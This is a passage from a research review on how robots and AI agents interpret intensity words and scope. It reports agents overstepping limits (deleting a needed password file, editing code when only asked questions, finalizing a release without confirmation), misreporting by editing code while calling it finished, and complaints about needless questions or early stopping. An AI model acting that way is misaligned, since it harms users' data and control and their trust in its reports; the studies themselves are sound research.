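Suppose that one person's pushes range from 2 to 10 N and another's from 5 to 40 N. If the first pushes with 4 N for "softly" and the second with 13.75 N, both pushes become 0.25 when each person's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled data preserve patterns such as whether a push builds up slowly and whether "softly" is weaker than "harshly", but they no longer show the force in newtons or that the second person pushed more than three times as hard.

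The researchers normalized the data so that differences in strength would not interfere with learning how words relate to movements. That is sensible for telling "softly" from "harshly", but a robot acting on 0.25 needs a minimum and a maximum to convert it back into a force. It would push with 4 N using the first person's range, but with 50 N if its own range were 0 to 200 N. Normalization removes the information that would help decide whether to use the instructor's scale or the agent's.

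The raw forces could help with that if the researchers also measured each volunteer's strength, as in the hand-squeezing experiment proposed earlier. But ten people are too few to settle the question, and pushing an arm through the air is very different from gripping something that can break.

Tejwani and colleagues also worked with physical therapists. A patient who hears "I will lift your leg gently" may wonder how gentle that is, but the therapist starts lifting right away, so the patient can feel how much force is meant. A robot could similarly start with a light force and let the person respond, provided that a light start does no harm.

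### Quickly and slowly

Speed is easier for a robot to control than force, and programmers have long connected speed words to numbers manually. In *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior*, Connell (2019) describes a small robot that takes spoken commands. When it hears a command to drive, a function the programmer wrote looks for words such as "slowly" and sets the wheel speed and a time limit. Connell thought that some things, including the force to apply, were hard to put into words, and suggested that people might guide the robot by hand instead.

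*SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-written parser with a language model, GPT-4, which turned commands like "trot forward slowly" into instructions for a four-legged robot. The prompt allowed five speeds: 1 or 0.5 metres per second forward, the same backward, and zero. GPT-4 could interpret a much wider range of sentences than Connell's function, but the researchers still limited "fast" to at most one metre per second, which is slower than most people walk. A fixed list of speeds is crude, but it prevents the model from choosing a dangerously high one.

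Vision-language-action models have no such list. They learn from demonstrations, usually by people operating the robot, and also pick up the demonstrators' pace. Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TempoVLA*, made the speed adjustable by replaying demonstrations faster or slower during training and adding a sentence to the instruction stating the speed as a number. In the version trained on the widest range of speeds, success peaked at 97.4 percent, at a speed somewhat above the demonstrators' own. It fell to 95.0 percent at half their speed and 89.4 percent at twice.

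These results roughly indicate which speeds suit the task. People who operate a robot remotely tend to hesitate, so going a little faster than they do does no harm and may even help. Going twice as fast causes more failures. The best speed also changes within a task. Jing and colleagues had a second model choose the speed as the work went on, so that the arm could move fast through empty space and slowly when it was about to touch something. A person who says "quickly" presumably also wants the arm to slow down before it touches a cup.

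The user of that system has to supply a number or leave the choice to the second model. In *TempoBridge*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) used adverbs instead. They put "quickly" or "slowly" in front of 30 instructions to an existing robot model, recorded the model's internal representation of the adverb each time, and averaged the results into one pattern for each word. Their program compares every word of a new instruction with these two patterns. It multiplies the arm's movements by 1.3 if it finds a match for "quickly" and by 0.7 if it finds a match for "slowly".

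They tested this on 40 simulated tasks, counting how often the robot completed the task at the instructed relative speed. The original model did so 52.6 percent of the time, and the new program 89.7 percent. If the measure only requires a run to be faster or slower than normal, a model that ignored the adverb could score about 50 percent by luck, so the original model may hardly have responded to "quickly" at all. Yet a simple comparison of its internal representations could tell the two words apart. As with the gripper that could only open or close, the information was there but didn't affect the movement.

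Lee and colleagues call 1.3 and 0.7 "fixed heuristic gains", chosen to test whether the words could change the speed at all. The gains multiply the model's normal pace, which came from human demonstrators, so "quickly" means a bit faster than a person working the robot by remote control. That is probably a safe choice, and closer to the instructor's scale than to the agent's. But the program sorts instructions into only fast, slow and normal, so "very quickly" can't produce a higher speed than "quickly", and "a little more slowly" gets the same 0.7 as "slowly".

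Speed may be part of a wider problem with instructions about how to do a job. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) retried runs in which robot models had failed. They tried each run again with a different random seed, with the same seed and a correction explaining what had gone wrong, and with a correction whose advice was reversed. Three general-purpose models succeeded in 28.2 percent of the retries that only changed the seed, 12.8 percent of those with an accurate correction and 11.8 percent of those with a reversed one.

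The comparison with plain retries is slightly unfair to the corrected runs, which kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between correct and reversed advice doesn't have this problem, and correct advice did almost no better. Two models designed to follow instructions better did somewhat better with correct advice than with reversed advice (6.8 versus 3.4 percent), but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either model.

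Park and colleagues suspect that models learn from their training data to use an instruction only to identify the task and to take everything else from the camera. A typical demonstration comes with one sentence, such as "put the carrot on the plate", which stays the same while the arm reaches, grasps and lifts. When the researchers added descriptions of each part of the movement, the robot followed the direction given in a correction about 84 percent of the time, up from 53 percent, with chance at 50 percent. Task success didn't consistently improve.

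The study covered instructions such as which path to take and which end of a carrot to hold. Its benchmark didn't test force or speed, but a model that ignores "grasp it by the green end", which has a clear right answer, is unlikely to have learned a subtle meaning for "firmly". For many present robots, then, the immediate risk is that a word like "firmly" changes nothing, or that the unfamiliar sentence makes the robot fail. The risk of overdoing it grows once engineers connect such words to force and speed, because they then have to choose a number for each word.

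### A limit set by pain

Robots that work near people need a limit on force that applies regardless of the instruction. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits for each region of the body, and the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 includes them. They are based largely on the point at which pressure begins to hurt, so they don't rise when the robot gets stronger. The 140 N guideline mentioned earlier, for clamping a hand or fingers, is one of them. The limits cover pressure as well as force because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat pad at the same force.

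When a person may be in the way, such a limit sets the top of the task's scale. It is easy to apply under admittance control, since the program can cap the target force before the controller acts on it. But a cap doesn't correct a misunderstanding, so the robot that judged "firm" against its own range would still press with 140 N instead of 160 N, about five times the threshold for a firm human press.

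The grip forces in the Tabero data were all well below the cap. The highest average was 90 N for both fingers combined.

The adverbs in that dataset changed the stiffness of the gripper but not of the arm. In one replayed task, the fingers pushed against their surroundings with a peak force of about 490 N at the "firm" setting and 169 N at the gentlest one. A robot with those settings could hold an object gently while pressing it against something with much more force than the guideline for a hand allows. Someone who says "gently" almost certainly means the whole movement, so the word needs to limit the arm as well as the fingers.

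### Why simulated success favours a harder grip

Wu and colleagues simulate objects as rigid to save computing time, so a carton of milk can't dent, and they count a trial as a success if the item ends up in the basket. A hard grip does well by that standard because it prevents slipping and can't crush anything. The firm instructions succeeded 86 percent of the time and the gentlest ones 52 percent, so a developer who selected models by success alone would have a reason to make the robot grip harder when told "gently". Wu and colleagues therefore also report grip force, but that doesn't measure how much the milk's owner would mind the harder grip.

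Someone may ask a robot to move a carton "gently" because the carton is open, because a child is holding the other side, or only because they want less noise. In the last case, the grip hardly matters and the robot should set the carton down slowly. This kind of simulator leaves out such reasons, and a dataset that maps "gently" to a tenth of the default stiffness doesn't distinguish between them.

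These grippers were also fairly weak. The average "firm" grip of 32 N is about the weight of 3.3 kilograms, far below the median woman's 25 kilograms in the grip-strength survey. The two kinds of grip aren't quite comparable, but a robot like this is unlikely to overpower its owner, and its labels have never been tested across a large capability gap. If engineers used the same percentages for a gripper with ten times the default stiffness, "gently" would mean 2,000 N/m, which these models learned as "firmly", and the success rate would probably go up.

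## Controlled tests of language models

When a language model manages a budget or edits a program, intensity means how much it does rather than how much physical force it uses. Users indicate this with words like "slightly", "substantially" and "thoroughly". Researchers can send the same request many times, change only one word, and compare what the model does.

### Ten words turned into numbers

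In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Architects in an invented business divided their time among three tasks, with shares that had to add up to 100 percent. The model changed the shares through a tool that accepted only numbers. Tabach ran each combination of word and starting point 30 times at each of two levels of randomness, for 6,620 runs in all.

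In the simplest version, the request was for the architects to spend "slightly" (or "drastically", and so on) more time on innovation, with no mention of how much they already spent. With randomness set to zero, the ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 percent in every run. "Moderately" gave 45 percent, less than "slightly". The stronger words gave 60 to 70 percent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" the highest.

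Half of the architects' time seems a lot for "slightly more", unless they were already close to half. But a person who received this request would also have had to guess. Tabach also never tested the request without an intensity word. Haiku may choose 50 percent whenever it is asked for more time on innovation, in which case the four weakest words had no effect on its answer.

When Tabach stated the current share, that starting level explained far more of the variation in the answers than the word did (0.782 against 0.079, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of this gap is expected, because Tabach's main measure is the final share, not the change. A model that always added 5 points for a weak word and 20 for a strong one would use the words consistently, yet its final shares would depend mostly on the starting share.

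The size of the change is more informative. When the architects started from zero, strong words ("considerably" and upwards) led to final values about 40 points higher than weak words did. If each word stood for a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 100 percent, that gap should shrink to about 20 points when they start from 50 percent.

| Starting share | Gap between strong and weak words if each used a fixed fraction of the room | Gap Tabach found |
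|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 40 points | about 40 points |
| 50 percent | 20 points | 5 points |
| 75 percent | 10 points | 0 points |

The model's answers converged much faster than the shrinking room for increases required. When the starting value was 75 percent, all ten words produced 80 percent, so a user who chose "drastically" would get the same result as one who chose "slightly", although there was room for a larger increase.

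At 89 percent, the words again had different effects. "Slightly" and the other weak words, up to "moderately", led to small increases in every run. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change, and "dramatically" led to one in only one of 30 runs. When it made no change, the model usually replied that the shares had to add up to 100 percent. But "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30 runs, to a median of about 91 percent. Tabach suggests that the model treats "drastically" as "as much as possible", a request it can always satisfy.

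Declining a "substantial" increase when only 11 points remain is defensible, since the user can then decide what to do. Acting on "drastically" but not on "dramatically" is harder to defend, since most people would use the two words interchangeably. More randomness spread the answers out but didn't change these patterns much.

Interpreting a word by the room available could help or harm when an agent can do far more than its user. It restrains the agent when a system is nearly full, as it did here. But strong words led to very large changes when there was plenty of room, and an agent that can take thousands of steps has plenty of room. Tabach's scale always ended at 100 percent, so the experiment can't show whether a higher ceiling would have raised the answers.

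It also tests only one model, uses only requests for increases, and has no human baseline. Tabach ranked the ten words personally, with help from a standard grammar of English. People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same amount, or take "moderately" as advice to be moderate. The results therefore show how Haiku converts these words into numbers, but not whether its users would object.

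### Graded words for strength, probability and length

An older study, *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023), compared a model with people. It described a game of tug-of-war in which players' strengths averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and asked for the threshold at which a player would count as "strong", "very strong" and so on. People answered by moving a slider. The researchers measured the probability that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, gave to each threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

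The model's answers were similar to people's for every phrase about strength that didn't contain a negation. "Strong" put the threshold above the average and "very strong" put it higher still. The model also handled phrases like "very strong for a beginner" when the researchers gave it separate averages for beginners, intermediate players and professionals. (The match owes something to a setting that Lipkin and colleagues tuned to people's answers to the other phrases.)

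The 2023 model did worse with "not strong" and "weak". It set the cut-off for "weak" too high, so it counted some players as weak whom people wouldn't. If a robot's language model made the same mistake with "gentle", it would accept presses that are too hard. This failure is poor evidence about current models, but it is a reason to test words like "gently" separately from words like "firmly".

The tug-of-war study also made the task easier by stating the average strength in each league, so the model only had to place a word within a comparison class it had been given. In the earlier example of a robot that could push with 200 N, almost all of the error came from using the wrong class.

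More recent tests of this kind mostly use words for probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, though people disagree widely about that word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that "possible" often expresses less doubt when a model uses it than when a person does.

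Larger models were more consistent with themselves. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a probability from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5 missed the original number by 4.6 points on average, and two smaller models in the GPT-5 family missed it by 9.0 and 26.8. The last error is slightly larger than a model would get by answering 50 every time. Consistency makes a model's use of a word predictable, but a perfectly consistent model could still give the word a different meaning than its user does. These tests also can't show what happens when the speaker and the listener have different ranges, because probability runs from 0 to 100 for everyone.

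Answer length is closer to that problem, because a model can write far more than most people want to read. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reports how much eight models wrote on 28 topics. Without a limit, the models averaged from 181 words (Grok 4) to 441 (Kimi K3). With a limit of 1,000 words, they averaged from 280 (Grok 4) to 881 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Sonnet 4.5 must have written at least about twice as much with the limit as without it, since no model averaged more than 441 words without one.

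A maximum can therefore act as a target. This is reasonable up to a point, because somebody who mentions 1,000 words probably doesn't want 200. This finding is also the closest these studies come to testing the effect of the agent's scale. None of them ran a direct test, which would ask an agent to "check this thoroughly", allow it 20 steps in some runs and 2,000 in others, and see whether it did a hundred times as much checking with the higher limit.

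### Work that nobody requested

A model that sets one number can only get the amount wrong, but a programming agent can also change things the user never mentioned. Qu and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 harmless requests to measure this and used it in about 7,500 runs. They count an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a store of login keys.

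In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old file with the only copy of some passwords that a live system needs. Three of the four programming agents tested deleted the passwords. "Tidy up" has no obvious endpoint, so the agents' error was partly about how much tidying the user wanted.

However, the definition mostly captures scope. Reading ordinary files never counts, no matter how many the agent opens, and neither does running the same check forty times. This fits the earlier point that an agent can safely read much more than it changes, but it also lets an agent waste hours on excessive checking and still get a perfect score.

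Qu and colleagues wrote 76 of their scenarios in two versions, one with a statement of what the agent was permitted to touch and one without it. They ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can also run other companies' models. Without the statement, the share of overeager runs rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Those scenarios were hand-picked. When Qu and colleagues also varied the files, the phrasing and other features at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Stating the scope probably helps, but the larger figure is better read as an upper limit than as the gain a typical user would see.

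The software around the model made a bigger difference. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI usually let the model carry on without asking, and between 5.4 and 27.7 percent of their runs were overeager. OpenHands asks before continuing, and between 0.2 and 4.5 percent of its runs were overeager. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in Claude Code, 27.7 percent, but a rate of only 1.1 percent in OpenHands.

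Asking first didn't seem to prevent agents from completing their tasks. OpenHands completed 74.8 percent and Claude Code 69.9 percent, although the OpenHands figure excludes runs that hit the time limit. The rates of overeagerness may all be somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic rules turned out to be fine. All of those errors came from one type of scenario, which was among the most common sources of flagged runs.

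In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for looking up private data in each area, such as banking or health care. They wrote each request in a precise, a moderately precise and a vague form, all needing the same minimum set of tools. For example, a request to "check my balance" needs one lookup, but an agent might also fetch past transactions and card details. The agents called almost exactly the tools they needed when requests were precise, and 2.7 times as many when requests were vague.

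Zhang and colleagues explain this with the same kind of trade-off that governs how hard to press when the intended force is uncertain. If omitting a needed lookup costs *c*₋ and making an unneeded one costs *c*₊, the agent should call a tool when

P(tool is needed) > *c*₊ / (*c*₋ + *c*₊)

If omitting a needed tool call is four times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a one-in-five chance of being needed. When a request is vague, more tools pass that threshold. Zhang and colleagues use this account to organize their results and don't present it as a description of what happens inside the models. Still, it suggests that an agent can understand a request quite well and overdo the task because it treats extra work as less harmful than it is.

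Under their deliberately strict standard, a tool counts as needed only if the literal words of the request require it. People who ask vaguely about their money may be glad to see more than a balance. But human judges rated most of the extra calls as unwanted or neutral, especially after precise requests, so the strict standard doesn't fully explain why so many calls were counted as unneeded.

### Questions treated as instructions

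Sometimes the user hasn't asked for any change. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions between people and a programming agent and cut each one off at a natural point. Another language model then played the user for up to three more exchanges. In one test, it asked only questions, such as why some code was slow or how feasible a new feature would be, and Lim and Neo recorded whether the agent created, edited or deleted any file.

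Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. All three had background instructions to make the smallest change that did what the user requested. In one session, DeepSeek answered a question about feasibility with "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another, Kimi edited the file after reasoning in writing that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution".

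An agent has some reason to read a question as a request for edits. People often phrase requests as questions, and the users in these sessions had been letting an agent write all of their code. Someone who asks why a page is slow may well want it to be faster. But wrongly making an edit causes more trouble than wrongly holding back. An agent that only answers can make the change after one more message, whereas an agent that edits three files leaves the user to find out what changed.

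Most of what the agents did was minor. Lim and Neo also scored, from 1 to 10, how far each session went beyond what the user had authorized. Across this test and two others, the averages were 1.53 for Kimi, 1.50 for DeepSeek and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score. A person who rechecked ten of the question-only sessions disagreed with the automatic judge on three, because the agent had edited only comments or documents. Such edits still count under the researchers' rule, but a user who cares only about the program would see fewer problems than the 31, 15 and 6 suggest.

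### Requests to keep going

An agent can also do too much by continuing to make changes when it could stop. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested this with refactoring, which means reorganizing a program without changing what it does. They chose 50 short solutions to standard problems and 10 highly graded pieces of student coursework, all of which they considered already clean. A simulated user then asked for refactoring ten times in a row without giving a reason or a target. Across five models, the agent left the code unchanged after only 454 of 3,000 requests.

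The table gives the results for the 50 short programs. The last column is the total number of lines the model added, deleted or edited before it first left the code unchanged, divided by the number of lines in the original program.

| Model | Average request at which it first made no change | Lines changed before then, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3rd | 9.4 times |
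| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5th | 8.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | near the 10th | 9.5 times |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near the 10th | 20.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 | near the 10th (never stopped early) | 31.0 times |

One round of editing was reasonable, because standard measures of code quality improved sharply after the first request. They barely improved after that, while the models kept adding code and making its parts depend more on one another. Some of the original programs had only 13 lines, so a small number of changed lines could equal several times the original length. For the coursework, which was well over a thousand lines long, the models changed between 0.5 and 0.9 times the original length before stopping.

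Opus 4.8 paused early but then resumed, making further changes totaling 6.7 times the length of the original, which brought its total to about 16 times. GPT-5.5 rarely paused, but its total was lower, at about 10 times.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn that they said it needed no more work. Opus 4.8 did this on the coursework in 72 percent of the turns where it made such a statement. The figure is doubtful because the researchers found the statements by searching for key phrases. The search flagged about 600 replies, and the agent had edited the code in roughly 170 of them. The researchers count these 170 as false alarms when they assess the search, but as contradictions when they assess the agents. An agent that wrote "the rest is already clean" while fixing one function could be counted among them without having contradicted itself.

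The effort setting is separate from the request and controls how much computation a model spends. GPT-5.5 kept editing one small program at all five effort levels, and at higher levels it more often undid its own edits. More computation evidently didn't help it detect that the work was finished.

It is debatable whether this counts as overdoing, since the user did ask, and Grice's maxim of quantity can support either view. A second request to refactor suggests that the first attempt left something undone, so looking again makes sense. By the fourth request with no complaint and no target, most colleagues would ask what was wrong. The agents asked for a concrete goal in 275 of the 454 turns in which they changed nothing. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who doesn't know when to stop asking, so their figures describe a bad case, not an ordinary session.

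### Whether more capable models overdo more

A more capable model may be better at working out what the user wants, but it can also do more before anything stops it, so it isn't obvious whether greater ability should make a model act more or less forcefully on a vague instruction. Several of these studies gave many models the same requests, so the models can be compared without differences in wording.

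In some tests, more capable models overdid tasks more. In the data-lookup test, the agents made between 1.18 times (DeepSeek-v3) and 2.39 times (its successor, v4-Pro) the minimum number of tool calls. In both model families with more than one member, the newer or larger model exceeded the minimum by more. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that completed at least 90 percent of their tasks crossed a boundary in roughly 43 to 61 percent of cases. The Llama models, which completed between 27 and 63 percent of their tasks, crossed one in fewer than 18 percent of cases.

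But a weak agent may look restrained only because it doesn't get far. DeepSeek-v3 also had the lowest score for calling the tools it did need. Suppose a weak agent gets far enough to cross a boundary in 40 percent of its runs, and crosses it in half of those. Its overall rate is 20 percent. A strong agent that gets that far in 90 percent of its runs, and crosses in a third of those, has an overall rate of 30 percent, even though it is less likely to cross when it has the chance.

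However, larger or more capable models sometimes overstepped less. Among three Mistral models with nearly the same success rate, the two larger ones crossed boundaries less often than the smallest. In *ScopeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and much better at keeping within scope.

Studies of code repair avoid much of this problem by examining only successful repairs. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. In one case that needed a single changed line, the typical repair added from 2 to 60 lines, depending on the model. Model size didn't predict how much a model over-edited. In a family of Qwen models, the 14-billion-parameter model over-edited less than the 32-billion-parameter one. Extra reasoning made some models' edits smaller and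 others' larger.

Wording had a steadier effect. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, where zero means no more editing than the fix needed. It fell for all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the repairs worked slightly more often. So these models could often have made smaller repairs without the added clause. They seem to have taken "fix my function" as permission to improve it, which users would want only in some jobs.

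*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) is the only study here that compares agents with people doing the same work. The researchers took successful solutions from 18 models, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the typical model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra changes were tests and documentation. For the code itself, an average of 89 percent of the agents' blocks were needed, compared with 86 percent of the developers'.

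The comparison with developers is a useful correction to the other studies, because a person's work would also fail a test of strict minimality. But the result depends on the method. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which does not count a block as unnecessary if removing it would change the program's behaviour in the same way as the human fix. By that standard, the agents did slightly worse than the developers.

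Across models, success on SWE-bench Verified had almost no relation to the share of a model's code that was needed (a correlation of −0.10). Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks, yet Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks. On DeepSWE, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. Perhaps ability matters more when a job has no clear end, but 17 models on one benchmark are weak evidence for that.

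More capable models overdo things more in some settings, mostly where the request is vague or the job is long, but not in general. The differences between models of similar ability are often larger than the effect of capability, so a developer can apparently get less unrequested work without choosing a weaker model.

None of these tests directly measures the gap in capability between a model and its user. In them, a "more capable" model is one that solves more of a benchmark's tasks, but the same model may far exceed one user and fall short of another. Most of the users were simulated or absent, and the researchers decided how much work those users wanted. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge the extra work, but those people had not asked for the work and would not have to live with the result.

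Neither the tests of numbers nor the tests of unrequested work can show how often agents exceed their scope because they misread a graded word like "thoroughly". Tabach varied the graded word but let the model choose only a number, while Qu and colleagues let agents act freely but did not vary such a word.

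## Records from deployed agents and their developers

In real work, the person who gave the instruction can object when the agent does too much or too little. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with programming agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, and looked for moments when the developers objected. The sessions ran from September 2024 to April 2026 and came from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public.

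### What developers objected to

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session and listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. In a second pass, it rejected every episode that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine. The model then labelled each episode by the form or forms of the failure, its cause, the damage and how it was resolved.

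"Self-initiated overreach", which means going beyond what the developer requested, made up 10.20 percent of the failure episodes, or about 1,640. These episodes occurred in at most 8 percent of sessions, which is the share if each came from a different session.

The true number is probably higher. The researchers told GPT-5.4 not to record failures in work the agent had decided to do on its own, such as unrequested refactoring, which is a typical case of overreach. The second pass also rejected about 2,060 episodes in which the agent did something unrequested but the developer didn't visibly object. That is more than the number finally labelled as overreach. Some of those developers may have welcomed the extra work, and others may have undone it without comment.

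The label also covers scope much better than intensity. Building something too elaborate or too simple for a loosely worded request counted under the labelling rules as misreading the developer's intent, which occurred in 26.95 percent of episodes. That figure therefore combines cases where the agent did too much, cases where it did too little, and misunderstandings unrelated to amount. In one of these misunderstandings, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, with no button for the next page.

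Exceeding a limit the developer had stated counted as breaking a constraint. Broken constraints were the most common failure, at 38.33 percent of episodes, though many of them were unrelated to doing too much. In one example, an agent turned a small database change into a full migration workflow. In another, the developer had asked for minimal code, and the agent added checks for unusual cases in data that had already passed validation. "Minimal" is a graded word too. Tang and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to the agent following its usual practice instead of the developer's stated preference.

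Overreach took two main forms. Some agents treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code, as in the question-only test described earlier. Others widened a narrow task by adding infrastructure or restructuring the program. In one session, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to 4:3, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. The question contained no graded word such as "firmly" or "thoroughly", so a better theory of how to interpret those words wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

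Developers took over the work in 13.33 percent of overreach episodes that had a visible resolution, compared with 5.52 percent for failures in general. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse. But only 9.33 percent of all episodes had a visible resolution. If the share was similar for overreach, the 13.33 percent represents about 20 takeovers among some 150 resolved episodes. The researchers counted a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in the chat, so the real rate could be much higher.

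Nine in ten of these failures only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation.

The number of failures per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, and so did the share of failures that involved overreach. Models improved greatly in that time, so this is some evidence against the idea that more capable agents must overdo things more, but it is weak because the tools and tasks also changed and most logs don't record which model was running. Broken constraints grew as a share of failures over the same period, and some of these were cases of doing too much.

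### Complaints in both directions

Users also complain about agents that ask too many questions or stop too early. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for accounts of agents that carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such accounts and sorted them into 23 categories. The table shows the six most relevant to how much an agent does.

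| Complaint | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4 percent |
| Used far more time, computing or money than the task warranted | 9.1 percent |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5 percent |
| Stopped before the task was finished | 4.5 percent |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2 percent |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2 percent |

Working outside the task and acting without asking together make up 11.7 percent of the accounts, while stopping early and asking needlessly make up 5.7 percent. Complaints about agents overstepping were about twice as common as complaints about agents doing too little.

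The two largest categories, complaints about stopping and about resources, are harder to classify. An agent can waste computing power without being especially thorough. One user described an agent that sent 50 items to a language model one at a time when a simple lookup would have worked. Agents that kept running without making progress often seem to have been stuck. Both kinds of complaint were most frequent in two communities for people who run models on their own computers. Mittal and colleagues suggest this may be because small self-hosted setups are less stable. An agent may therefore fail to stop because it is not very capable.

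People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares don't show how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues checked this by asking 73 experienced users to each read short scenarios for five of the categories and report whether they had met those failures themselves. The ranking from their reports was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey's ranking is uncertain too, but the two-to-one ratio clearly can't be used to estimate how often agents err in each direction.

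The same users rated how serious each failure was on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking needlessly scored 1.93 and stopping early 2.35, both significantly below the other categories. Acting without asking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are rough estimates of the penalties in the decision theory described earlier, and they favour an agent that leans towards asking.

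However, they apply to only one failure at a time. Suppose undoing an unwanted change takes 30 minutes and answering a question takes one. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that the user doesn't want the change is more than one in thirty. If it faces 60 such choices in a day, the user spends an hour answering questions, which most people would consider more than a minor nuisance.

### Emphasis written for earlier models

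AI companies' advice to developers offers more direct evidence on the capability gap. Many developers keep the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request, when they switch to a newer and more capable model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* says that telling GPT-5 to be thorough can backfire. With other models, developers might have written "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and told the model to get "the FULL picture before replying". Given such instructions, GPT-5 "might overdo what it would naturally do". In OpenAI's example, the model makes too many tool calls, such as searches and file reads, to gather context.

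An invented case shows how this could happen. An older model opens four files before answering, but the developer wants about ten. The developer adds "Be THOROUGH" and the model opens ten. A newer model would open nine without the phrase. With it, the newer model opens 15 if the phrase still adds six files, or 22 or 23 if it multiplies the number by two and a half. The developer still wants about ten, and added the phrase only to correct a habit that the newer model doesn't have.

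A prompt written for an older model poses the same problem as the leaflet written for human thumbs. The robot in inverse reward design would interpret "thorough" based on which agent the author had in mind. A model could do something similar if it had the prompt's date and intended model, but system prompts seldom include that information.

"Full" may cause more trouble than "thorough" because it implies an endpoint. An agent that takes the word literally has to keep reading until nothing relevant is left, which could mean thousands of files in a large program. An older model presumably stopped long before then whatever the prompt said, so the developer had no reason to add a limit.

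Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives similar advice about tools. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse a tool if developers wrote the prompt to stop earlier models from neglecting it. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

Both versions contain the same condition, so a literal reader would treat them alike. The emphasis matters when it is unclear whether the condition is met. Under the rule for tool calls given earlier, an agent that considers a missed call four times as bad as an unnecessary one should use the tool when there is more than a 20 percent chance it is needed. "CRITICAL" suggests that a missed call is much worse than that. If the agent takes it to mean 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5 percent and the agent calls the tool in many more doubtful cases.

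On this account, the model responds sensibly to an exaggeration. The developer didn't think a missed call was a disaster, but had learned that the older model ignored calmer wording. Similarly, people raise their voice for someone who is hard of hearing, and are then too loud if the next listener hears well.

Anthropic also reports that the instruction "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes Opus 4.6 overuse tools, and suggests telling the model to use the tool when that would improve its understanding of the problem. Anthropic says Opus 5 checks its own work well without being told to, so old instructions to verify everything can make it check too much. The company advises developers to delete these instructions rather than soften them.

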